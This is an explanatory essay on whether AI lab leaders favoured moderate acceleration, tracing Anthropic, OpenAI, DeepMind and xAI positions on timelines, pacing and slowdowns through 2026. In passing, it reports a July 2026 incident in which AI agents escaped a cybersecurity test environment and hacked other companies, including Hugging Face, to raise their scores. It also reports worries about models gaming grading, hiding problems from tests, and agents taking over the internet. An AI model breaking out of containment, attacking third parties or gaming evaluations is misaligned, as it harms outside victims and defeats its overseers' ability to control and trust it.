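# Did leading AI lab researchers favour moderate acceleration? Safety positions and the race to build advanced AI

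## What "moderate acceleration" means and who is said to have favoured it

Moderate acceleration means speeding up the development of artificial intelligence while taking its dangers seriously and accepting some delays because of them. In September 2025 the writer Remmelt Ellen applied the idea to the founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He argued that these researchers "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists" by choosing courses of action that sped AI up considerably, or locked its development in, and defending them with safety arguments that he thinks fail. The founders had said they wanted to put safety first, and people who worried about AI gave the company money, staff and goodwill on that understanding. The same question applies to every frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

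The four companies that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. A group of OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 after a dispute with OpenAI's leadership. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and his co-founders include Jared Kaplan, who had studied how language models improve with size, and Jack Clark, who ran policy at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. Paul Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI alongside Amodei and later served as a trustee of the body that elects members of Anthropic's board.

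### Ellen's claim and its limits

Ellen describes five courses of action by Amodei and his circle: they scaled up the GPT models at OpenAI, founded Anthropic, which came to compete on capabilities, lobbied for rules that required little of it, built ties with the US military and its contractors, and campaigned on risks that Anthropic could address with little sacrifice. The first two bear directly on the speed of AI development. The other three have more to do with whom the company answers to, and Ellen's account of them doesn't show whether AI arrived any sooner. He bases his conclusion on the first two, and thinks the effect of each was too large for any later good work to offset.

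Scaling means training a larger model on more data with more computing power, while keeping the basic design much the same. In 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and other OpenAI researchers reported that performance improves along a predictable curve as those three inputs grow. Companies could then budget for gains that had previously been only a hunch.

The other idea is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano, Amodei and others published in 2017. People pick the better of two samples of a system's behaviour. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people would prefer. Training then adjusts the original system to score well with the second model. The method lets people steer a system towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. It also makes a chatbot useful enough to sell. The same research can therefore count as both safety work and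 acceleration, and much of the dispute about Anthropic's founders concerns such work.

Ellen called his argument a countercase and warned that it was not a balanced analysis. He left out other good things that Anthropic's people had done, and admitted that this felt unfair. He skipped the details of their technical safety research because he saw no advance in it big enough to justify the speed-up. He focused on eight people, especially Amodei, and told employees who joined later that the argument was probably not about them. He also conceded that his account makes GPT look like the work of safety researchers alone, although Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling effort and Alec Radford led the work jointly with Amodei.

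Ellen's argument rests partly on his doubt that anyone can ever control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) well enough to keep it safe. If he is right, almost any speed-up is a loss. Someone who thinks the problem can be solved could accept his whole account of the history and still disagree with his judgment of it.

The history is also disputed. Ellen took much of it from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but said they didn't have time to respond in detail. The employee has inside knowledge but also an obvious stake, and outsiders can check little of this.

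### The quarrel over the label

One reader objected to the word "accelerationist", which to them suggested either effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for the fastest possible technological progress, or an older extremist hope of hastening society's collapse so that a new order can replace it. Neither describes most people at Anthropic. Ellen replied that he had written "moderate" to mark this difference, since the researchers obviously had safety concerns and had tried to delay releases.

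The reader was not satisfied, because "moderate accelerationist" seemed as loose as "moderate communist", which could describe a Chinese party leader who presided over state capitalism or an American democratic socialist. The term might mean a person who would find human extinction only somewhat bad, a company that thinks the benefits of speed could outweigh the costs, or a company that broke its informal commitments in about half of its actions. Ellen agreed that he had left the term undefined, and he rewrote his introduction to describe what the researchers did "in effect".

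The correction makes the claim clearer and narrower. Even if every step of Ellen's argument holds, it does not show that anyone *favoured* acceleration, because a person can have an effect without wanting it. Showing that someone favoured acceleration requires separate evidence.

### Four questions inside one claim

The statement that leading researchers favoured moderate acceleration can answer any of four questions:

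- What speed did they want?
- What speed did they expect? Part of the answer is a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Another part is takeoff speed: how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.
- Did their actions speed AI up?
- How much difference did those actions make? The measure is the counterfactual speed-up: how much earlier a capability arrived than it would have without a given person, paper or company.

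Ana, a hypothetical researcher at a frontier lab, would like AI capabilities to grow at half their present rate. She expects the rate to double instead, and thinks AI will match human researchers within three years. Last year she published a method that makes training cheaper, and every lab now uses it. Her work did speed AI up, but only slightly, because another team was about to publish the same method and the field would have had it five weeks later without her. Ana could be counted as a supporter of slowing down because of what she wants, an enthusiast because of what she expects, or an accelerationist because of what she published.

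Disputes about the pace of AI often confuse the speed people want with the speed they expect. In August 2026, after staff at the leading labs had signed an open letter about slowing AI, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want. In his account, the opponents ask for "fast" progress but have a fairly modest pace in mind. The signatories expect progress to speed up far more sharply once AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and they want to avoid that. One signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, said he wanted a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today. Mowshowitz sympathises with the letter and relied on a handful of quoted statements, so his claim about most signatories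 is an informed reading rather than a count. It does show that a person can ask for a slowdown and still want AI to progress faster than it does now.

Timelines and takeoff speed are also separate questions. A common argument at OpenAI in its early years was that developers should build powerful AI sooner, because if they started later, they could apply a larger stock of computing power to it all at once. Someone who believes this may want a short timeline because they want a slow takeoff, so it would be misleading to call them "for" or "against" speed.

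The size of an action is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported that, in his group's model, delaying a lab's large training run by six weeks while its other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay, and other models would give other numbers. But six weeks of visible restraint could plausibly delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, and a conspicuous push forward could likewise bring them closer by less than it seems to.

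### Maximum speed, pacing and a pause

Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) described opinion in Silicon Valley as ranging between two poles. Accelerationists want AI's capabilities to grow as quickly as possible, without interference from government or from safety worries they consider overblown. "Doomers" think AI is almost certain to cause human extinction unless someone radically constrains its pace and direction. The e/acc movement, which appeared in 2022, is at the accelerationist end. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by the movement's founders, starts from thermodynamics and describes life as matter that rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. e/acc supporters generally treat the risk of extinction from AI as negligible and trust competition to handle any risk that remains.

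On this scale, Anthropic is the cautious company, and OpenAI, Meta and Google are closer to the accelerationists. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ellen, because Vox ranked the companies mainly by what their leaders believe and what rules they support, and a company can hold the most cautious beliefs in its industry and still push the industry forward. The same article noted that some people in effective altruism, the charitable movement that shaped Anthropic's outlook, consider the company's pace of releases reckless.

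Amodei stated his own preference a month before Ellen wrote, in a podcast interview with John Collison, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He rejected stopping the technology, which he thought impossible given foreign rivals and the trillions of dollars behind it, but he also declined to argue for maximum speed. He wanted safety measures that would slow AI "only" a little, such as accepting economic growth of 9 per cent a year instead of 10 and using the difference to buy insurance against the risks. After ten years, output would be about 9 per cent lower than it would have been at the faster rate. The remark shows that he was content with nearly all the speed available, but does not quite show that he wanted to increase it.

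Pacing is more restrictive than that, because it means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities grow, without halting development. Amodei had come to support it a year later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm this, while training and technical progress continue (Amodei, 2026). By then he, Kaplan and Clark had signed the open letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but did not ask for the slowdown itself (Fortune, 2026).

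A full pause stops frontier development, at least for a time. Lifland and his colleagues want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China will not agree, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it. In the essay they were answering, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. A related proposal is a moratorium only on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for one.

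Ellen uses "moderate acceleration" to describe what people do, whereas maximum speed, pacing and a pause are policies they can advocate. The same executive can therefore call for pacing in an essay and still accelerate AI at work.

### Race to the bottom, race to the top

Whether such an executive is being inconsistent depends partly on how competition affects safety. In a race to the bottom, developers cut safety to keep up with one another. Each may want to be more careful but fears that taking the time would give the lead to someone worse. Anthropic hopes instead for a race to the top, in which a careful competitor succeeds commercially and leads others to adopt its safety practices. Amodei described the company's course as "a middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast, with the aim "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

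The plan requires Anthropic to stay near the front, since few rivals would copy a company that was losing. This also makes the plan hard to distinguish from ordinary ambition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives feed a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Ellen thinks the company made the race to the bottom worse. A fair test would examine whether rivals copied Anthropic's safeguards or its speed, and they may well have copied both.

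### What each kind of evidence can settle

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions:

- Public statements show what leaders were willing to say they wanted and expected on a given date, but not whether they meant it or what their work did.
- Surveys and petitions reach beyond a few famous names, though survey answers depend on the wording and on who replied, and a signature shows agreement only with the text above it.
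- The record of papers, product releases and investments establishes who did what and when, and leaves open both the motive and what would have happened otherwise.
- Written company policies reveal the conditions under which a company said it would slow down, while only its behaviour when those conditions arrive can show whether the policy binds it.
- Estimates of counterfactual speed-up address the question of how much difference anyone made, always by comparison with a world that nobody observed.
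- Race models work out what competitors would do under stated assumptions, and cannot tell us whether real labs meet them.
- Experiments can test how players behave in a simplified race, with stakes far smaller than those facing the head of a frontier lab.

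## What lab leaders have said about timelines and speed

When campaigners proposed a pause in March 2023, Musk was the only one of the four companies' leaders to support it publicly. By September 2026 all four had endorsed some kind of slowdown, though as late as January 2026 Amodei wrote that nobody could slow the technology much. Over the same period, the leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner.

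### 2023: an early start and the pause letter

Altman set out OpenAI's position in the February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He treated the timeline (short or long) and the takeoff (slow or fast) as separate questions, and wrote that many people at OpenAI considered a short timeline with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations. He expected developers to find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early. He also expected the takeoff to be slower in that case, because less computing power would lie unused (the overhang argument). A slow takeoff would give the public and governments time to adapt.

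Altman wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and to get independent review before training them. He did not say at what capability level this would become necessary. His case for starting early also depended on a prediction that a slow takeoff would follow. In January 2025 he said on Reddit that a fast takeoff seemed more plausible to him than it had a couple of years earlier, which weakens that case, though he did not say so.

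Anthropic published *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. The company thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, and said that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave well reliably. It did not say how fast AI should be developed. It argued that some dangers would appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers needed access to frontier models. Anthropic admitted that such research might speed up the technology it feared, but thought that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying obsolete systems. If safety proved unattainable, the company said it would collect the evidence and raise the alarm, so that governments and other institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

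Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in which it asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and to help governments regulate faster.

Musk signed the letter, although he had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada earlier the same month. When he introduced xAI in July, he said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause looked unrealistic, so he would build advanced AI himself. He said superintelligence was five or six years away. Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He agreed that developers should become more careful, and said that OpenAI was not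 training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. Amodei gave his fullest explanation in 2026, and it may differ from what he thought at the time.

In October 2023 Christiano wrote that a long, global and well-enforced pause, with limits on making computer chips, would considerably reduce the risk of catastrophe. He was less sure about the effects of a pause in Western countries alone, because developers elsewhere could catch up and chips would keep improving. He forecast slower progress than the companies did, giving a 15 per cent chance by 2030, and 40 per cent by 2040, of AI that could build a structure around the sun to capture its energy.

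### Shorter forecasts, and a wish for longer ones

Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. In May 2023 he had asked the US Senate to license powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably surpass the smartest human within two years. In January 2026 he predicted this would happen by the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, about a year later than his earlier prediction.

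In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) wrote that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, might come as early as 2026. He means systems more capable than Nobel prize winners across most fields, running in such numbers that they amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He explained that he usually talked about risks because the development of AI "seems inevitable", driven by market forces, whereas people can still change how likely the dangers are. On that view, there is little point in arguing about speed, and a company does more good by working on safety. His August 2025 remark about giving up roughly one point of economic growth in ten follows the same reasoning.

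His co-founders made similar forecasts. Clark told a US House committee in June 2025 that he expected truly transformative AI by the end of 2026. Kaplan told *The Guardian* that December that humanity would have to decide between 2027 and 2030 whether to let AI systems train their own successors, which he called the biggest decision yet.

When Hassabis and Amodei shared a stage at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he expected AGI later than Amodei did, and put the odds of it arriving by the end of the decade at about even. He added that a somewhat slower pace than he was predicting would be better, so that society could get the transition right, but that this would need coordination. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline to his own. He explained that he was not acting on that preference because foreign adversaries were building the same technology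 at a similar pace and an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

A few days later Amodei (2026) published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers. It forecast AI as capable as all humans within two years, which Fortune (2026) described as possibly his most explicit forecast yet. Amodei complained that during the alarm of 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people had "called for extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. He called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology untenable, arguing that if one company held back, others would build it almost as fast, and if all the democracies held back, autocracies would continue. He did allow for a modest slowdown, in which democracies could deny autocracies advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully. Semafor summed up his advice to democracies as moving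 fast enough to outpace the autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concluded that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing".

By June Amodei wanted much stronger regulation, though he was not yet asking for slower progress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trend linking computing power to ability continued for just another year or two, and he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground, and asked for mandatory third-party tests and government power to block dangerous releases. He thought stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if the strongest systems came to look more like nuclear material. In medicine he wanted looser regulation, because he feared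 that drug regulators would be too slow for the treatments AI would help to discover.

### Why Amodei called for a slowdown

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He explained that he had not wanted this before because the question about a pause was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own in the world and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Trying to learn about the dangers of advanced AI from them felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, so researchers can now study how it arises and whether their remedies work.

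Two developments in 2026 changed his mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he feared that progress could become too fast for people to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. To raise their scores on the company's cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Amodei thought it a mistake to dismiss the incident because the damage was small or because it happened at one company. Less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wrote that a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause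 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The two concerns support each other. The incident gave him an example of what badly aligned agents do, and the faster progress gave him reason to think the next ones would be much more capable. The six-to-twelve-month forecast is his own estimate, and he gave no calculation for it when he made the case.

He believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. The writer Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, listed the four uses he had in mind:

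- **Operational excellence**: better monitoring and containment of models, and removing faults from training data and from the tasks on which models practise.
- **Alignment**: better ways to train models to behave as intended.
- **Interpretability**: working out what happens inside a model, which Amodei likened to a scan of its brain.
- **Testing and evaluation**: a wider range of tests, because more capable models get better at looking well-behaved while hiding problems.

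Vonk (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Amodei said researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside the models, and estimated that a focused effort could greatly improve that understanding in one to two years. The slowdown he wanted was therefore roughly as long as he thought the research needed.

Critics of the essay doubt that estimate. Lifland and his colleagues don't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, and they think making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a long enough delay probably requires an international agreement. Ball complained that all four kinds of work produce knowledge that stays inside the company, where it does not help a user decide whether to trust a model. Amodei mentioned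 public debate as another use of the time, but only in passing.

He proposed to gain this time by placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian states. He wanted to do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That condition is demanding because a slowdown would have to apply about equally to Anthropic and its domestic rivals, and China would have to slow down too or remain behind.

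In November, Amodei in effect conceded that his company speeds AI up, which bears directly on Ellen's charge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the race to the top works better for a company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He presented this as a drawback of the strategy, not its aim. He denied that the strategy meant rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI, and thought that Anthropic's record justified the tension, despite many mistakes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence so that it could also race to the top, and was thereby encouraging others to do both. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

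### How the others answered

Altman began talking about pacing AI development before Amodei's essay appeared. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that in late July 2026 he told journalists at the US Capitol that he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". He also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society enough time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". Axios described him as a leading proponent of acceleration and said the Hugging Face breach had rattled him.

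On 12 September, Sam Altman replied to Amodei within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Manton Reece, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", said that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. The next day, he said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

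Altman's reasons differ somewhat from Amodei's. In July Altman wanted time for society to prepare, which was also a theme of his 2023 essay. Amodei mainly wanted time for alignment research. The difference would matter because a company that slowed down for research could speed up once the research succeeded, even if hospitals and banks were still exposed to attack.

Musk wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Musk's interest is unclear, because he owns a competing lab and might gain if the leaders slowed down, but he also gains as a supplier when Anthropic grows.

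Hassabis answered that the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that he had called for such a body in July. He had also called for urgent action in what he described as a "precious window before AGI arrives", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*.

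In October he sounded less keen on government action. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of his interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that he called it completely wrong to regulate something its makers do not yet fully understand, because the rules would almost certainly be bad, and bad rules do more harm than none. This need not contradict his July remarks, since a standards body could develop technical tests without detailed legislation. But it suggests that he and Amodei, who wants binding law, agreed on less than the headlines implied.

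According to the same account, he long put AGI at least five to ten years away, cut this to three to five years at the start of 2026, and said two to three in the interview. His standard for AGI is unusually strict. Under a test he proposed in February, an AI that knows only the science from before 1901 would have to work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. His forecast may therefore be bolder than the same forecast from someone who defines AGI as a system that can do most office work.

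Christiano, whose forecast had been the slowest of the group, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, *Forbes Australia* reported. He worried that training rewards models for high scores more than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

| Person | Date | Forecast | Preferred speed | Condition attached |
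|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2023 | AGI soon, or far off | Early AGI, gradual growth afterwards | Leading developers may later need to agree limits |
| Altman | July to September 2026 | None in these remarks | Pacing | More capable models make it necessary |
| Amodei | October 2024 to August 2025 | Powerful AI perhaps as early as 2026 | Nearly full speed | Safety measures should cost only a little growth |
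| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI in one to two years | Slower than he expected, with only a modest slowdown feasible | Democracies keep advanced chips from autocracies |
| Amodei | September to November 2026 | Agents able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Slower growth in capabilities, no pause | The US keeps its lead, and Anthropic stops if safety proves impossible |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | Somewhat slower | Others coordinate |
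| Hassabis | September to October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | Supports the direction of Amodei's plan | Details need refining |
| Musk | March to July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | A pause | He thought it unrealistic and built AI himself |
| Musk | January to September 2026 | AI smarter than any human by 2027 | Agreed with Amodei | None stated |
| Christiano | October 2023 | 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, for vastly superhuman AI | A long global pause, ideally | Worldwide enforcement and limits on chips |
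| Christiano | November 2026 | High risk of takeover within three years | None in this warning | None |
| Clark | June 2025, then summer 2026 | Transformative AI by the end of 2026 | Signed the letter asking for tools to slow down | An international effort |
| Kaplan | December 2025, then summer 2026 | A decision on self-training AI between 2027 and 2030 | Signed the same letter | An international effort |

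### Commercial interest and Karpf's criticism

Every one of these leaders except Christiano has money or a career at stake in the answer. Predicting a short timeline helps a company raise funds, because investors then expect its product to be enormously valuable soon, and a warning can have the same effect. Quartz thought Amodei's January essay read partly as a positioning statement. But he also said things in it that hardly helped him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him naming AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, which he found "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

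The political scientist David Karpf used the point about interest to argue against the September essay. He accepts that Amodei means what he says. But Anthropic, already ahead, was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei, Karpf wrote, was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company listed its shares in November. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise them if they got in the company's way. The proposals would have the government require everyone to do the kinds of testing that Anthropic already does.

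In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic could restrain it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron. He expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He wants the government to use its power to force restraint, and argues that AI companies would slow themselves down if they were liable when their products hacked websites and the penalties were severe.

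The best reply is that Amodei asked for regulation by law, not self-regulation. In his September essay, he called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. He had already proposed in June that testing be compulsory and that the government be able to block releases. On the day of the September essay, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, repeated the request for such a law. Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position in his November essay. In passages that Mowshowitz quoted with approval, he said that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Both he and Mowshowitz thought that liability was not enough on its own.

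This answers the charge of self-regulation, but the conflict of interest remains. A rule can be good for the public and convenient for the company that proposes it, and Amodei's critics don't have to show that he is insincere to worry about how he would treat a rule that was inconvenient for Anthropic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quoted, thought the plan would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. A slowdown that preserved the current gaps between companies would suit whichever one was ahead. Anthropic would show its sincerity better by supporting a specific rule that would make it lose its lead.

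### Audiences and conditions

Leaders also choose what to emphasise. Amodei wrote in 2024 that he and Anthropic talked little about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists, so we can't infer how hopeful he was from how often he mentioned danger. Altman spoke of maintaining confidence in American companies at a time of public alarm. That week, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning and Congress was angry about the Hugging Face incident. The outcry may explain the timing and warmth of the September replies, but it can't explain Altman's July remarks or the June request for binding regulation, which came before it.

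The conditions attached to these statements are a bigger problem. In 2026 Hassabis said he would slow down if others coordinated, and Amodei said he would if the United States kept its lead. Anthropic, Amodei's company, had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That may well be true, but until an agreement exists, an executive who sincerely wants everyone to slow down will behave the same as one who merely finds it useful to say so. The statement doesn't commit the executive to anything until the condition is met, which may never happen. Outsiders can learn more from whether a leader works to meet the condition, for instance by supporting ways to verify a deal, and from whether a company slows down at all on its own.

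The leaders also did not say how much slower they meant. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) revisits his comparison of AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be proposing about 50 km/h. After the November essay offered a first voluntary step of 14 days, he revised the figure to 85 km/h. His own advice is to stop the car. The numbers are rhetorical, but people who agree that AI should be "slower" can support very different policies.

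### Does the change show that the earlier view was wrong?

Amodei rejected a pause in 2023 and asked for a slowdown in 2026. He does not present this change of mind as an admission of error, and the two positions are consistent. If researchers learn more from a month with a capable model than from a year with a weak one, it makes sense to slow down later, when models are more capable.

His defence of the earlier view has gaps, though. The 2023 letter called for using the time for independently audited safety rules and faster regulation as well as experiments on models, and neither the rules nor the regulation required AI that could act on its own. By June 2026 Amodei was complaining that legislation takes years and that governments were at least a year behind. An earlier start would have helped with that. He answered in the June essay that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have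 aimed at the wrong dangers, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. This is a fair point about detailed rules, but it applies less to slow preparatory work such as training auditors.

The comparison with bacteria is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own case for building frontier models. In *Core Views*, the company said it needed them for safety research. If researchers could learn so little about alignment from the models of 2023, training them did little for that research at the time, and the stronger justification must have been to hold a place at the frontier for later. That is a reason to compete, but its benefit depends on what the company does once the models become informative.

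The shift within 2026 is harder to explain by new facts alone. In January, Amodei wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself, and in the same essay he called a substantial slowdown untenable. He had therefore foreseen the acceleration he reported in September. Either it came sooner than he expected, or seeing it happen, together with the Hugging Face incident, persuaded him when the forecast had not. Support from other labs and growing concern in Washington may also have made a slowdown look less futile.

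Ellen made his accusation before any of this, and it concerns earlier years. Of the four company heads, Altman published the clearest argument from those years that building AGI sooner would be safer. He made it in 2023 and presented it as the view of many people at OpenAI.

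## What surveys and petitions show about researchers' preferences

Altman did not say how many people at OpenAI thought an early start was safest. The closest thing to a count from that year is a survey of AI researchers in general, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for taking part. They reached about 18,500 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

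### The speed researchers wanted in 2023

One question asked respondents how fast AI would have to advance worldwide in the following five years for them to feel most hopeful about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
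| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (38.4 per cent) than slower (34.7 per cent), and the median answer was the current speed. Few wanted a drastic change, though three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

"Somewhat faster" is the answer closest to moderate acceleration, but moderate acceleration also involves concern about safety. On another question, 70 per cent said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Since 65.3 per cent wanted progress to be at least as fast as it then was, at least 35.3 per cent would have held both views (70 + 65.3 − 100). By the same calculation, at least 8.4 per cent would have wanted both more safety research and faster progress, or about 27 per cent if the two opinions were unrelated. These are estimates, because Grace and colleagues put many of their questions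 to only a random part of the sample. Still, wanting more safety work without slower progress seems to have been a common position among AI researchers, well beyond Anthropic.

The assumption that all projects change speed together matters because it removes competition between them. A researcher who would like everyone to slow down may still oppose slowing their own lab while rivals carry on. So researchers' answers about a coordinated change in speed are a poor guide to what they would do while competing.

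The respondents were published researchers from universities and companies around the world, and most probably did not work at a frontier lab. They may also differ from the 85 per cent who did not reply. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, and where they checked for such a bias, they found none large enough to change the results much. Answers about optimism may also depend on the wording of the question, as the forecasts did. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116.

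The survey also dates from 2023, so "current speed" meant the speed of that year. Respondents then gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics within 27 years. Less than three years later, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that AI was already "making frontier math breakthroughs". Someone who was happy with the pace in 2023 could find the pace in 2026 much too fast, even if their views had not changed.

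### What lab staff asked for in July 2026

Jain wrote this in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that Amodei, Kaplan and Clark had signed. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

The signatories argued that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They said society "may need the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and the rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

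The letter leaves open whether anyone should slow down, which some press coverage missed. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), stressed that the letter was "not a call to change the pace of development now".

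He thinks so many people signed because the careful wording let them support preparation without believing that the time to act had come or endorsing a particular view of the danger. "Pacing" also sounds milder than "pause" or "shutdown". Fortune found the language slightly vague and suggested that the signatories may have had the regulatory climate in mind. Anthropic had recently withdrawn two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of one of its models after officials raised concerns. People with very different views could sign the text, so their signatures are weak evidence for any one of those views.

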